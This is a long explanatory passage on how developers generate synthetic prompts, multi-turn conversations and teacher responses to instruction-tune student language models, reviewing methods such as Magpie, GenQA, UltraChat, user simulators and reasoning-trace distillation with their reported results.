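For exam-style questions, the script supplies a topic, the model lists 40 subtopics, and the script's random number picks one. The model then has to write a question that is not about the subtopic but needs expertise in it. Without that odd condition, a prompt about cultural anthropology tended to produce questions such as who the father of cultural anthropology is. Chen and colleagues tested several designs on 3,000 questions each by measuring how similar every question was to its nearest neighbour. This design and one with two nested lists gave the most variety. A version that told the model to choose "uniformly" from its own lists did less well, which fits the colour result. (Lists of topics can guide the writing of red-teaming prompts in the same way.)

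GenQA used such prompts to produce 11 million questions with almost no human-written examples. To test the data, the researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter base model of Meta's Llama 3 family and scored it on AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT model compares each response with one from GPT-4. With equal amounts of text, the student won 7.75% of comparisons after training on GenQA and 7.11% after training on Evol-Instruct data. Training on more of GenQA did not raise the win rate, which was 9.31% with a subset of 238 million tokens and 9.20% with the full set, more than ten times as large. When the responses were instead compared with those of a weaker model, Llama 3's own 8-billion-parameter chat model, the student won 23.57% of comparisons with the full set and 20.41% with the subset.

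Personas work like topics, except that they vary the person asking. For example, a developer might prompt the teacher model to write a question that a night nurse or a retired surveyor would ask an assistant. The largest collection, Tencent AI Lab's Persona Hub, has a billion personas drawn from web data (*Polypersona*, 2025). *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) reports that the public release contains 200,000 of them and credits the project with showing that personas can diversify synthetic training data.

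Such numbers can overstate the variety. *DeepPersona* (2025) describes current synthetic personas as often shallow and simplistic. Its more detailed personas brought simulated citizens' answers on a personality test 17% closer to real national data, though this result is about realism, not training a student. A model also tends to invent some kinds of persona more than others, so *Persona Generators* (2026) optimises for covering the whole range of people rather than the average user. This also produces hostile and antisocial personas that safety training normally suppresses.

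### Starting from an empty user turn

*Magpie* generates prompts without seeds or topics. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) give a chat model only the special tokens that open a user's turn. The model continues the text as any language model would, usually by writing a user's request. They then submit that request in the normal way, and the same model answers it.

This works even for models that were never directly trained to write user messages because their training left the prompt out of the loss. Xu and colleagues suspect that such models still memorise something of the prompts they were tuned on. Generating a thousand prompts and responses with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model cost about 12 cents. The method requires control over the template, which commercial interfaces usually do not give. When Chen and colleagues sent GPT-3.5 an empty message two million times, it returned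 answers instead of questions, and only 15% of them were unique.

Xu and colleagues trained the Llama 3 base model on a range of datasets. The table gives the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length, against GPT-4 Turbo, and the accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems:

| Training data | Source of the prompts | Conversations | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
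| Self-Instruct | Llama 3 8B, from seeds | 100,000 | 7.21 | – |
| Evol-Instruct | ChatGPT, by rewriting | 143,000 | 8.52 | 42.91 |
| GenQA | Mainly Gemini, from lists | 6.47 million | 9.05 | 43.14 |
| ShareGPT | Real users | 112,000 | 9.73 | 48.67 |
| WildChat | Real users | 652,000 | 14.62 | 48.75 |
| Magpie, filtered | Llama 3 8B, empty turn | 300,000 | 22.66 | 52.24 |
| Magpie, filtered | Llama 3 70B, empty turn | 300,000 | 25.08 | 47.92 |

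Most of these rows differ in who wrote the responses as well as the prompts, so they don't isolate the effect of the prompts. The cleanest comparison is between Self-Instruct and the 8-billion-parameter version of Magpie, because the same model wrote both datasets. Even without filtering, Magpie scored 21.99, three times Self-Instruct's score. Magpie had more data, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. The responses may explain part of it. If Xu and colleagues followed the original Self-Instruct recipe, the model imitated short worked examples when writing the Self-Instruct responses, but answered the Magpie prompts as it would answer a user.

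The table also weakens the case for Evol-Instruct over real users' prompts, because the ShareGPT conversations, the kind of data Vicuna used, did slightly better.

The mathematics column shows a gap in Magpie's coverage. Llama 3's official chat model scores 71.72 on GSM8K, about 20 points more than either Magpie student, but its score of 22.92 on AlpacaEval 2 is no better than theirs. Over half of the prompts the 70B model wrote are requests for information, and few require reasoning. Xu and colleagues added 150,000 prompts about mathematics, code and reasoning, which they generated by telling the model in advance what kind of assistant it was. With these prompts added, the GSM8K score of the student trained on the 70B model's data rose from 47.92 to 63.08.

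Magpie also plots its prompts on a two-dimensional map, where they span the areas covered by Alpaca, Evol-Instruct and a third synthetic set. But such a map mainly shows whether a topic occurs at all. A few dozen mathematics problems would be enough for the subject to appear on the map, while a student model may need thousands to learn it.

### Working back from human text

Instruction backtranslation generates instructions for existing text. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA on 3,200 human-written pairs of instruction and response to predict the instruction from the response. They then ran this model on 502,133 passages from the web, so that a recipe, for instance, would get a request for that recipe. The method needs no teacher because the responses are human-written.

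Many web passages are bad answers to any question, so Li and colleagues had a second model, trained on the same pairs to write answers from prompts, rate every new pair out of five. They kept the best 41,821, or 8%. Without this selection, adding more data did not improve the student.

"Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation" measures how fast a student improves with more data by fitting the formula w = α log N + C, where w is the win rate against InstructGPT-003 and N is the number of examples. A larger α means that each doubling of the data raises the win rate more. α was 6.95 for backtranslation, 5.69 for Evol-Instruct, 4.43 for human-written Open Assistant data and 1.99 for Alpaca. Better responses, rather than better prompts, may explain much of Alpaca's gap, because α rises from 1.99 to 5.40 when GPT-4 answers the same Alpaca prompts.

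The web passages added variety, mostly among rarer kinds of request. They also limited it, because people publish many recipes and articles but not everything that users ask an assistant for. The finished model still did badly on requests for unusual formats such as ASCII art.

### Remembering earlier batches

Lingo and Chhajer's method, Dynamic Context Evolution, gives the generator a record of what it has already produced. First, the model estimates the probability that another model would produce the same idea, and the system discards any idea at 10% or more. The system then embeds each remaining idea and rejects those with a cosine similarity above 0.85 to any stored one. Finally, it rebuilds the prompt for every batch with the ten latest ideas, examples from overcrowded areas and a count of ideas per category. The prompt also includes one of four rotating instructions, such as to fill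 the emptiest categories or to work without electricity.

The share of late near-duplicates fell to zero for both packaging ideas, from an average of 5.6% over three runs, and exam questions, from 34%. These zeros are limited evidence of improvement, because the test counts pairs above the same similarity limit that the filter enforces. The filter alone also reached zero. The rate without the filter also depends on the embedding model used to measure it. When Lingo and Chhajer re-measured one unfiltered packaging run with another model, they got 0.8% instead of 4%.

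Rebuilding the prompt seems to add variety that deleting duplicates cannot. The full system's packaging ideas formed 17 or 18 clusters in each of three runs, compared with 9 in a single run with the filter alone. But the number of clusters depends on the settings, and with a smaller minimum cluster size the unfiltered ideas formed more clusters than the system's. Steering also reduced the share of ideas that the duplicate filter rejected, from 30.1% to 11.0% with Claude Haiku 4.5.

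Lingo and Chhajer used the results to train classifiers that predict the categories the generator had assigned, not to train an instruction-following model. The classifier for packaging scored 30.5 out of 100 with the full system's data and 15.2 with unfiltered data, but for creative writing the scores were 3.6 and 15.0. They attribute the mixed scores to the small number of usable examples left after filtering.

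The first of the three parts would also be risky for instruction data. In an unfiltered run, it would have rejected 852 of 1,000 ideas, including 826 that were predictable but not duplicates. Users often make predictable requests, so a filter like this could raise novelty but lower coverage.

### Prompts that miss the weak spots

*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested what generated prompts add for models that are already instruction-tuned. The researchers started with human-written training problems in mathematics and science. In each of five rounds, they had the model generate 500 more problems, then retrained it from the same starting point on everything collected so far. GPT-5-mini checked and corrected all the answers.

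With Self-Instruct prompts, the average score of Qwen-3-4B, a small Chinese open model, rose only from 71.10 to 71.45. The human-written problems alone raised it to 71.92, so adding the generated ones seems to have reduced the gain. The difference is small for a single model, but it went in the same direction in all five models tested.

A separate analysis by Luo and colleagues suggests why. They estimated Llama-3-8B-Instruct's mastery of individual skills before and after training on prompts it had written by imitating a few examples, a simpler method related to Self-Instruct. On grade-school mathematics, the model got better at some things it already did well, such as problems about money, and worse at weak areas such as algebra and scheduling. They argue that, without guidance, a model mostly writes the kinds of problems it can already solve. The skill estimates are rough, because a language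 model decided which skills each problem needs, but the pattern also appeared on other tests.

Their own method, KITE, lists the skills that the model seems to lack and asks for problems that need them. While the model writes, KITE multiplies the probability of each token by its rank to the power 0.75, which boosts the tenth most likely token by a factor of 5.6 relative to the first. It then samples ten answers to each problem and keeps the problems on which the answers disagree moderately, since these are neither too easy nor too hard.

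KITE raised Qwen-3-4B's average to 72.86 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's from 43.45 to 45.2. Llama's score was still 44.9 without the boost for unlikely tokens, but it was 43.2, slightly below the starting score, without the list of weak skills. Coverage of the right skills therefore mattered more here than added randomness. These results don't contradict the large gains that Wang and colleagues got from a base model, which had not yet learned to answer at all. Because the checking was external, the results are also better evidence about the choice of prompts than about learning from a model's own mistakes.

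### Repetition and model collapse

Lingo and Chhajer distinguish repetitive synthetic data from model collapse, although people sometimes use that term for both. Repetition occurs within one dataset, while the generator stays the same. Model collapse is a decline over generations of models, each trained on the output of the last.

The difference matters most for rare material. Suppose one in 10,000 of a model's prompts is about beekeeping. A dataset of 10,000 prompts then has a 37% chance of containing none. If the developer notices, the same model can still write beekeeping prompts on request. But if a new model learns only from this dataset and then writes the next one, the topic may not reappear, and each generation can lose more rare material in the same way.

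Luo and colleagues work out the cost of such losses for a simple case, linear regression with T training examples and d features. If the features are uncorrelated, the expected extra error on new cases is

σ² / (T − d − 1) × Σₖ cₖ/λₖ

where σ² is the noise in the answers, cₖ is how much feature k varies in the real cases, and λₖ is how much it varies in the training data. With two features that vary equally in both, the sum is 2. If the second one has only a hundredth of its real variation in the training data, the sum becomes 101, and the error is about fifty times as large with the same number of examples. A language model is not a linear regression, but the formula shows how narrow data can do harm that more of the same data only slowly repairs.

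They also observed a decline in practice when they repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on its own imitations of Wikipedia text. Its predictions of real Wikipedia text got worse with each of five generations. Raising the temperature did not prevent this, but KITE's boost for unlikely tokens kept the predictions stable.

But collapse is not inevitable. Luo and colleagues cite Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who found that the error stays bounded if developers keep the original human data and add the synthetic data to it. In Luo and colleagues' longest run, a small Llama model improved over nine generations, though by less each time. They kept the human-written problems throughout and used GPT-5-mini to check every answer, two safeguards that a dataset written entirely by one teacher lacks by default.

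## From single prompts to conversations

A Self-Instruct example has one prompt and one response, but people often continue the conversation. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected about a million conversations between users and OpenAI's models for *WildChat*. Counting a user message and its reply as one turn, about 41% of the conversations have more than one turn and 3.7% have more than ten.

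In a conversation, users can ask for things that they can't ask for in a single prompt. "Make it shorter" means nothing without an earlier reply, and "No, I meant the river" corrects one. A user may also change the subject, and the assistant then has to drop the old one. The user's next message often depends on the assistant's reply. In one generated dialogue about a broken Google Play account, the assistant suggests clearing the app's cache, and the user asks how to do that. A different suggestion would have led to a different question, so nobody can write the user's side in advance as a fixed list.

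Small models do worse on the second turn of a conversation. On MT-bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades a first answer and a follow-up out of 10, Zhao and colleagues report that Vicuna's score fell from 6.68 on the first turn to 5.57 on the second. GPT-4's own scores were about the same on both turns (8.96 and 9.03).

### The loss in a conversation

Suppose a user asks how many vowels "hello" has, and the assistant answers "Two". The user then asks "And consonants?", and the assistant answers "Three". A script joins the four messages into one text, and the supervised loss counts only the assistant's words:

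L = − log p("Two" | first question) − log p("Three" | first question, "Two", second question)

If the student gives the two answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.25, the loss is 0.22 + 1.39, or about 1.6, leaving out the tokens that end each turn. The word "Two" is a target in the first term and context in the second, while the question "And consonants?" is only context. A conversation with ten replies therefore gives the student ten replies to train on.

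### One model writes both sides

The cheapest way to get a conversation is to have one model write both sides. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Baize*, call this self-chat. They took about 55,000 questions each from Quora and Stack Overflow and had ChatGPT write a whole conversation around each question in a single pass. This produced 111,500 dialogues for about $100. They also trained a separate healthcare model on another 47,000 dialogues, seeded with questions from a medical dataset.

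The prompt describes a transcript of a human and an AI assistant chatting about the seed question. Under its rules, the human asks about related topics or earlier parts of the conversation and stops when there are no more questions, while the assistant "tries not to ask questions". The prompt ends with an exchange of greetings, which ChatGPT continues. The method relies mainly on this prompt to control quality. The rules also affect the student, whose training data will contain few examples of an assistant asking what the user meant.

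ChatGPT's replies were shorter in these transcripts than when it answered one message at a time, presumably because it was imitating a transcript rather than answering a user. For the next version, Xu, Guo and colleagues replaced each reply with one written separately by a second ChatGPT instance. The average length per turn roughly quadrupled for the Quora dialogues and doubled for the Stack Overflow ones. This method also cost more, because every call has to include the conversation so far. If the user's messages were left unchanged, some follow-up questions may refer to a point that is missing from the new reply.

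### Two models take turns

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*, built the UltraChat dataset with two instances of ChatGPT. One was the teacher, and the other was a user simulator, which received each reply before writing the next message.

The opening messages come from three sources:

| Type of request | How ChatGPT wrote the openings |
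|---|---|
| Questions about the world | From 30 topics, each with 30 to 50 subtopics, and from 10,000 things that Wikipedia mentions often |
| Writing | From 20 kinds of text, with about 80% of the requests then made more detailed |
| Help with existing text | Five instructions for each passage from a web collection |

Ding and colleagues kept about 500,000 questions of the first type. They also report 500,000 openings of the third type, but their 10,000 passages would give only 50,000, so one of these figures must be wrong. During each conversation, they prompt the simulator to be concise and to take account of earlier turns. For writing requests, the prompt also repeats the goal of producing and refining a piece of text.

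The resulting dataset has 1.47 million dialogues, averaging 3.8 turns each and 309 tokens per message, compared with 53 tokens per message in the single-pass Baize data. ChatGPT rated the coherence of both datasets at 9.06 out of 10, so taking turns seems to have added detail but not coherence.

Ding and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on UltraChat. ChatGPT, acting as the judge, gave the resulting model 9.02 out of 10 and Vicuna 8.96. Both models scored 54% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model can tell true claims from false ones. UltraChat is about twenty times as large as the set of real conversations used to train Vicuna, so the extra simulated conversations brought little or no advantage.

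### Real opening messages, new replies

WildChat supplies opening messages written by users rather than generated by a model. Zhao and colleagues offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024, without an account, to anyone who agreed to the release of their chats. The dataset holds 1,039,785 conversations in 68 languages from about 205,000 IP addresses. Users' messages average 296 tokens, versus 20 for Alpaca's prompts.

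Real conversations are not necessarily representative, though. In a sample of English conversations, 62% of the opening messages asked for help with writing and only 7% for help with code. More than 10% of user messages were flagged as toxic by at least one of two classifiers. Zhao and colleagues used software to remove names, phone numbers and other personal details, but left the toxic content in for researchers to study.

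A later release runs to July 2025 and needs more cleaning. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, found huge spikes in daily conversations late in the data. It dropped everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of this activity, which it describes as non-conversational.

A developer can build training data from WildChat by keeping a user's message and replacing the original reply with one from the teacher. This works best for the opening message. A second message such as "that was too long" reacts to what GPT-3.5 wrote and may make no sense after a shorter answer. For a longer conversation, a user simulator has to write the later user messages, so only the opening message comes from a person.

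### Where simulated users go wrong

Most user simulators are assistant models prompted to act like a person, and they keep habits from their assistant training, such as thanking the assistant too readily. Ding and colleagues deleted excessive thanks from UltraChat, along with the "You're welcome" that followed, but the simulated user still accepts the assistant's reply. A person who gets a wrong answer may complain or ask again. If the simulated user moves on instead, the student trains on the wrong answer and gets no example of how an assistant should handle a correction.

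Simulators also drift into the assistant's role. Ding and colleagues saw this when they gave the simulator only the conversation so far, so they added prompts that assigned it various user personalities. A likely cause is that the instruction-tuning loss trains a model to write the assistant's messages and not the user's. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, kept GPT models in role by swapping the user and assistant labels, so that the simulator wrote its messages under the assistant label. This did not work with Google's Gemma 3. The loss excludes user messages, so one written in the wrong role does not train the student directly, but the student does train on the teacher's answer to it.

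A third problem, probably the hardest to fix, is that simulated users rarely misunderstand anything. In self-chat, one model writes both the explanation and the reaction to it. Even when separate instances play the user and the assistant, the simulated user can usually follow whatever the assistant writes. Simulated users may sound unsure, but this is a poor substitute for real confusion. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, found that GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages as a simulated customer, twice the rate for people, even when its instructions were clear.

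Zhou and colleagues had 451 people and 31 simulators play customers in the same 165 airline and shopping tasks, with the same assistant. Of the people's messages, 29.0% were short and 15.3% were polite, compared with 1.0% and 49.0% of the messages from GPT-4o, one of the simulators. The assistant completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The people were also playing a role, so real customers may be even less patient.

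Zhou and colleagues tried to reduce these differences by describing them in GPT-5-mini's prompt. On 50 tasks, some of the model's habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained a user simulator instead. They used 344,000 WildChat conversations and computed the loss on the user's messages rather than the assistant's, with a short summary of the user's goal as context. They also added a token for ending the conversation, because assistants prompted to play the user tend to continue endlessly. Starting from a base model worked better than starting from an instruction-tuned one. When their simulator, UserLM-8b, replaced GPT-4o as the user, GPT-4o as the assistant solved 57.4% of coding and mathematics problems, down from 74.6%.

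Naous and colleagues take the lower figure as more realistic, but a simulator can also make an assistant fail by garbling the task. In the customer-service test, UserLM-8b scored only 62.0 for similarity to people, against 76.0 for the best simulator, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. It did better on ordinary chats, where Liu and colleagues compared simulators with a thousand real conversations:

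| Author of the user's messages | Turns | User's words per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 7.0 | 150 |
| UserLM-8b | 7.4 | 90 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.0 | 418 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.0 | 659 |
| GPT-5.2 with a persona written for the task | 7.0 | 2,102 |

Many of the real conversations came from WildChat, which gave UserLM-8b an advantage. The last row shows a risk of using personas, which developers use to add variety to single prompts. The persona tripled the number of words, and GPT-5.2's messages contained far more personal details, all invented, than real users' messages did.

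Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, looked at whole populations of users. A language model described how the user behaved in each conversation, and an algorithm sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters. If P and Q are the shares of real and simulated conversations in each cluster, and M is their average, the gap is the Jensen–Shannon divergence

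JS = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

where KL(P ‖ M) = Σ P log(P/M), summed over the clusters. It is 0 when the two populations behave alike. For coding conversations, two groups of real users had a gap of 0.028, while the best of 24 simulators, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a gap of 0.246 from real users. On writing tasks the best score was 0.411, from UserLM-8b. Gemini's coding users missed the terse, commanding style of many real ones and added greetings and thanks.

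Part of this gap may come from the assistant. The simulators talked to a 2026 model, whereas the real users had talked to older GPT models that probably gave them more to complain about. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem in their comparison and still found large differences. Mehri and colleagues narrowed the gap slightly, to 0.226 for coding, by choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as the simulator for each conversation.

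Developers may miss such gaps if they use a model to check for realism. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that use tools, a model judge scored simulated users higher on average than the human reference dialogues (0.851 against 0.772). *ToolTurns* attributes this partly to longer conversations and a more cooperative style.

*SimulatorArena* (2025) is more positive, arguing that simulators can be an effective, cheap substitute for people when testing assistants. That can be true even if simulators behave unlike people, as long as better assistants still get better scores. In training data, unrealistic behavior could harm the student, because it learns from the replies to whatever the simulated users write. That harm is a reasonable guess, but these studies did not measure it because they did not train assistants on the conversations.

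### Planning the conversation first

Another approach is to plan a conversation before a model writes any of it. Asthana, Ion and Collins Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, did this for mathematics tutoring and emotional support, where experts use many strategies but a prompted model keeps repeating a few. They started from real conversations in which each message has a label for its purpose, or "move", such as asking a question or making a suggestion. A small network generates a new sequence of moves, and a language model then writes a message for each one.

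The planner is a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which learns to produce each sequence x with a probability proportional to its reward:

P(x) = R(x) / Σ R(x′)

The sum runs over all possible sequences. The reward is higher for sequences that resemble real sessions both overall and in their individual steps. If there were only two possible sessions, with rewards of 3 and 1, the planner would produce the first 75% of the time and the second 25%. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the reward, so it would tend to produce the first session every time.

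The GFlowNet's tutoring plans matched real sessions more closely than the other two methods did. On a measure of how much the order of moves differs from real conversations, the GFlowNet scored 0.145, ordinary reinforcement learning 0.267, and GPT-5.6-terra writing whole conversations by itself 0.367. Real conversations scored 0.063 when compared with each other.

The finished text was less convincing. Generated conversations were scored from 0, if a classifier could not tell them from real ones, to 100, if it separated them fully. The planned tutoring sessions scored 81.1 and GPT-5.6-terra's own scored 97.3. For emotional support, the planned conversations scored 97.4, slightly worse than the 94.2 for reinforcement learning. Asthana and colleagues did not test whether the messages followed the plan. Still, this approach could affect what the student inherits, because the strategy comes from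 human experts and only the wording comes from the teacher.

### The conversations behind Beam

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company combined several of these methods in November 2026. Beam is a large model whose weights anyone can download. The company first trained two intermediate models, one for tasks such as coding and one for safety, accuracy and helpfulness. The second trained on the conversations described here and later served as a teacher for the final Beam.

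Reflection started with heavily filtered WildChat messages from as late as August 2025. Many WildChat users paste in the same templates, so the company kept at most three identical prompts from each cluster of similar ones, which keeps common requests in the data without letting them dominate it. A user simulator then continued the conversations, which ran from 1 to 32 turns.

Long simulated conversations tend to become repetitive. Reflection cut each one at the first reply that repeated an earlier reply word for word, or at the first follow-up message that a model classified as unnecessary. This keeps the useful beginning of a conversation that the simulated user continues for too long.

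Further filters removed whole conversations, including those where a reply leaked the developer's hidden instructions without good reason, such as by mentioning that it had been told to use a warm tone. A student trained on such replies could learn to talk about instructions that its own users never see. Reflection also removed conversations with non-English text in the replies or the reasoning behind them, and ones where the model guessed at current facts or at the results of tools it did not have. These filters mostly check the assistant's side, so they would not catch a simulated user who is too polite.

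The responses often came from earlier checkpoints, which are versions of Beam saved from previous training. Reflection used them especially when the right response depended on which facts the model had learned. For example, to train Beam to decline questions it couldn't answer, Reflection had an earlier checkpoint answer each factual question 16 times at each of six levels of reasoning effort. If the checkpoint mostly declined to answer and was otherwise wrong, Reflection kept a response that declined to guess. If it was mostly right and otherwise declined, Reflection kept a correct answer. Another company's model would have learned different facts, so its confident answers could train Beam to state things Beam hasn't learned.

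The open-ended conversations make up 15.1% of the examples and 24.5% of the tokens for this intermediate model. In other parts of the mixture, an unnamed open-weight model wrote the answers to questions about long documents, and people wrote some of the examples about Beam's identity.

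## What a student learns from one teacher's answers

Reflection drew Beam's training answers from several sources. Having one stronger model answer every prompt is simpler, and this became common after Stanford researchers released a small model called Alpaca in March 2023.

### Alpaca and its tie with the teacher

In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 expand the 175 Self-Instruct seed tasks into 52,000 instructions and answer them all. Wang and colleagues call this model InstructGPT-003 in their tests. The Stanford group simplified the pipeline by requesting twenty instructions per call, where Self-Instruct got at most seven, and by keeping one instance per instruction. Generating the data cost less than $500. Training Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on it took three hours and cost less than $100.

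Five of the Alpaca researchers compared the model with its teacher, text-davinci-003, on the assistant-style test from the Self-Instruct project, without knowing which model had written which response. Alpaca won 90 comparisons to text-davinci-003's 89.

With 179 decided comparisons, chance could shift Alpaca's share by about seven points in either direction. The result therefore rules out a large gap in these five readers' preferences on these prompts, which is impressive for such a small and cheap model. It can't show that Alpaca knew as much as its teacher, because many of the test instructions ask for things like emails and social media posts, which give a reader few facts to check. The test instructions also resemble the seeds, so Alpaca had trained on similar requests.

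There are other reasons to doubt that Alpaca equalled its teacher, text-davinci-003. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-3, a much larger model than Alpaca, on answers from the same teacher, and it still performed well below text-davinci-003. Taori and colleagues also warn that Alpaca makes things up often, even compared with text-davinci-003. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, but the capital has been Dodoma since 1974.

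### The argument that imitation copies style

Two papers from May 2023 turned this kind of doubt into a general argument:

1. People who compare responses reward form, such as a confident tone and a tidy structure.
2. A model can learn this form from few examples.
3. A model's knowledge comes almost entirely from base training, and instruction data adds little to it.
4. A student can therefore come close to its teacher in a preference test while knowing hardly more than its own base model.

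Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, studied student models trained on ChatGPT's answers. They collected about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research dataset, and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on Discord. They trained GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on portions of this data, up to 150 million tokens. About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' responses with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, and rated about 70% of the best student's responses as good as ChatGPT's or better.

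But on tests with fixed answers, which covered general knowledge, coding and factual questions, the students did no better than their base models, and more data did not help. The table gives accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions whose answers are in Wikipedia, on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
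| 6,000 questions in the style of the test, with ChatGPT's answers | 22 | 27 |

Meanwhile the students' style moved steadily towards ChatGPT's. Gudibande and colleagues compared each response with one from ChatGPT to the same prompt. Since ChatGPT does not answer the same way twice, they also compared two ChatGPT responses with each other, which gives a rough ceiling:

| Measure | Untuned LLaMA | 20M tokens | 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT response |
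|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's response | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

### Do raters reward form?

In one of the paper's examples, the student and ChatGPT were asked how one reinforcement-learning method improves on another. Both answers opened with an overview, listed the differences and closed with a summary, but ChatGPT's was mostly correct and the student's was completely wrong. A crowd worker without training in the subject would probably not notice the student's errors.

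The numbers are less direct evidence than the example because the crowd workers rated responses to everyday requests, while the accuracy figures come from factual questions and other benchmarks. A student could really be good at everyday requests and still do badly on the benchmarks. Showing that raters reward form itself would require varying the form of a response while keeping its content fixed, which Gudibande and colleagues did not do.

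The fall in accuracy from 17 to 10 may also overstate the damage. Natural Questions counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, and a student trained to chat may give the right name within a full sentence. Gudibande and colleagues attribute such losses to tension between conversational training data and the benchmarks. Even so, if the conversations had passed on much of ChatGPT's knowledge, at least one benchmark score would probably have improved.

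### How few examples are enough?

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) used no teacher model. They trained the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples: 750 from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, 200 they wrote themselves in a uniform tone, and 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions. Their "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis" is that a model gets its knowledge and abilities almost entirely from pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which formats to use with people.

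On 300 test prompts, crowd workers rated LIMA's response as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and text-davinci-003's in 65%. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a version of Alpaca built on the same 65-billion-parameter base model and trained on 52 times as many examples. Adding just 30 hand-made dialogues to the training set greatly improved LIMA's conversations over several turns. The training set had only 13 examples of fully or partly refusing a harmful request, and LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, though to only six of the ten with malicious intent.

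LIMA's results are good evidence that a model can learn form from few examples. They are much weaker evidence about where its knowledge comes from, because they are mainly preference ratings, and the argument starts from the claim that such ratings reward form. The wikiHow responses in LIMA's training data average 1,811 tokens, while Alpaca was trained on a teacher's short answers. If the crowd workers preferred long, thorough responses, LIMA would have beaten Alpaca even without more knowledge.

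A student also learns some aspects of form sooner than others. In Gudibande and colleagues' data, the students had ChatGPT's authoritative tone by 20 million tokens but used lists in the right places only about half the time. Deciding when an answer needs a list takes some judgement about the question, and the students kept getting better at it up to the largest dataset.

### What narrow imitation adds

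The last row of the Natural Questions table seems to contradict the claim that instruction data adds little knowledge. ChatGPT wrote 6,000 new questions and answers from ten seed pairs, and training on them closed 5 points of the smaller LLaMA's 14-point gap with ChatGPT and 7 points of the larger one's 11-point gap. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that copying one specific behaviour is far more feasible than copying a whole model.

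But the students may not have learned many new facts. The seeds came from the benchmark's own validation set, so the data also taught the students to reply with a bare name or date, as the scoring requires. Six thousand facts are very few compared with what Wikipedia covers. Most of the gain probably came from LLaMA putting answers it had already learned into the form the test accepts, which would also explain why the larger base model gained more.

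Gudibande and colleagues take a similar view, describing tuning as a way to train a model to extract its own knowledge. They add a warning about teachers that know much more than the student. If the base model has never learned a fact, training it to state that fact mainly trains it to guess. (Reflection had the same concern when it used earlier checkpoints of Beam to answer factual questions.)

### Reasoning traces

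A student can learn more when the teacher's responses include the working as well as the answer. Suppose a prompt asks for 17 × 24. If the response is only "408", the student is trained to produce the result in one go. If the response is "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408", the student is trained on each step, which is fairly easy to predict from the steps before it and useful for other multiplications. Microsoft applied this idea in 2023 by training Orca on explanations from GPT-4.

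The idea became much more successful with reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used supervised training alone to train six smaller open models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, for two to three passes over 800,000 examples. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the company reports that these students did better than the small models it tried to train directly with reinforcement learning.

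In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) then built a public dataset of the same kind. They had QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, write 1.2 million responses to questions about mathematics, code and science, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them. QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, even though its own scores were lower. The table compares their student, OpenThinker3, with DeepSeek's student of the same size. AIME is a mathematics competition for American school students, LiveCodeBench tests programming, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam collects very hard questions from experts.

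| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DeepSeek's 7B student | OpenThinker3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 8.0 | 38.0 | 53.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, June 2024 to January 2025 | 16.3 | 34.5 | 51.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.6 | 33.2 | 53.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 12.7 | 12.4 | 10.2 |

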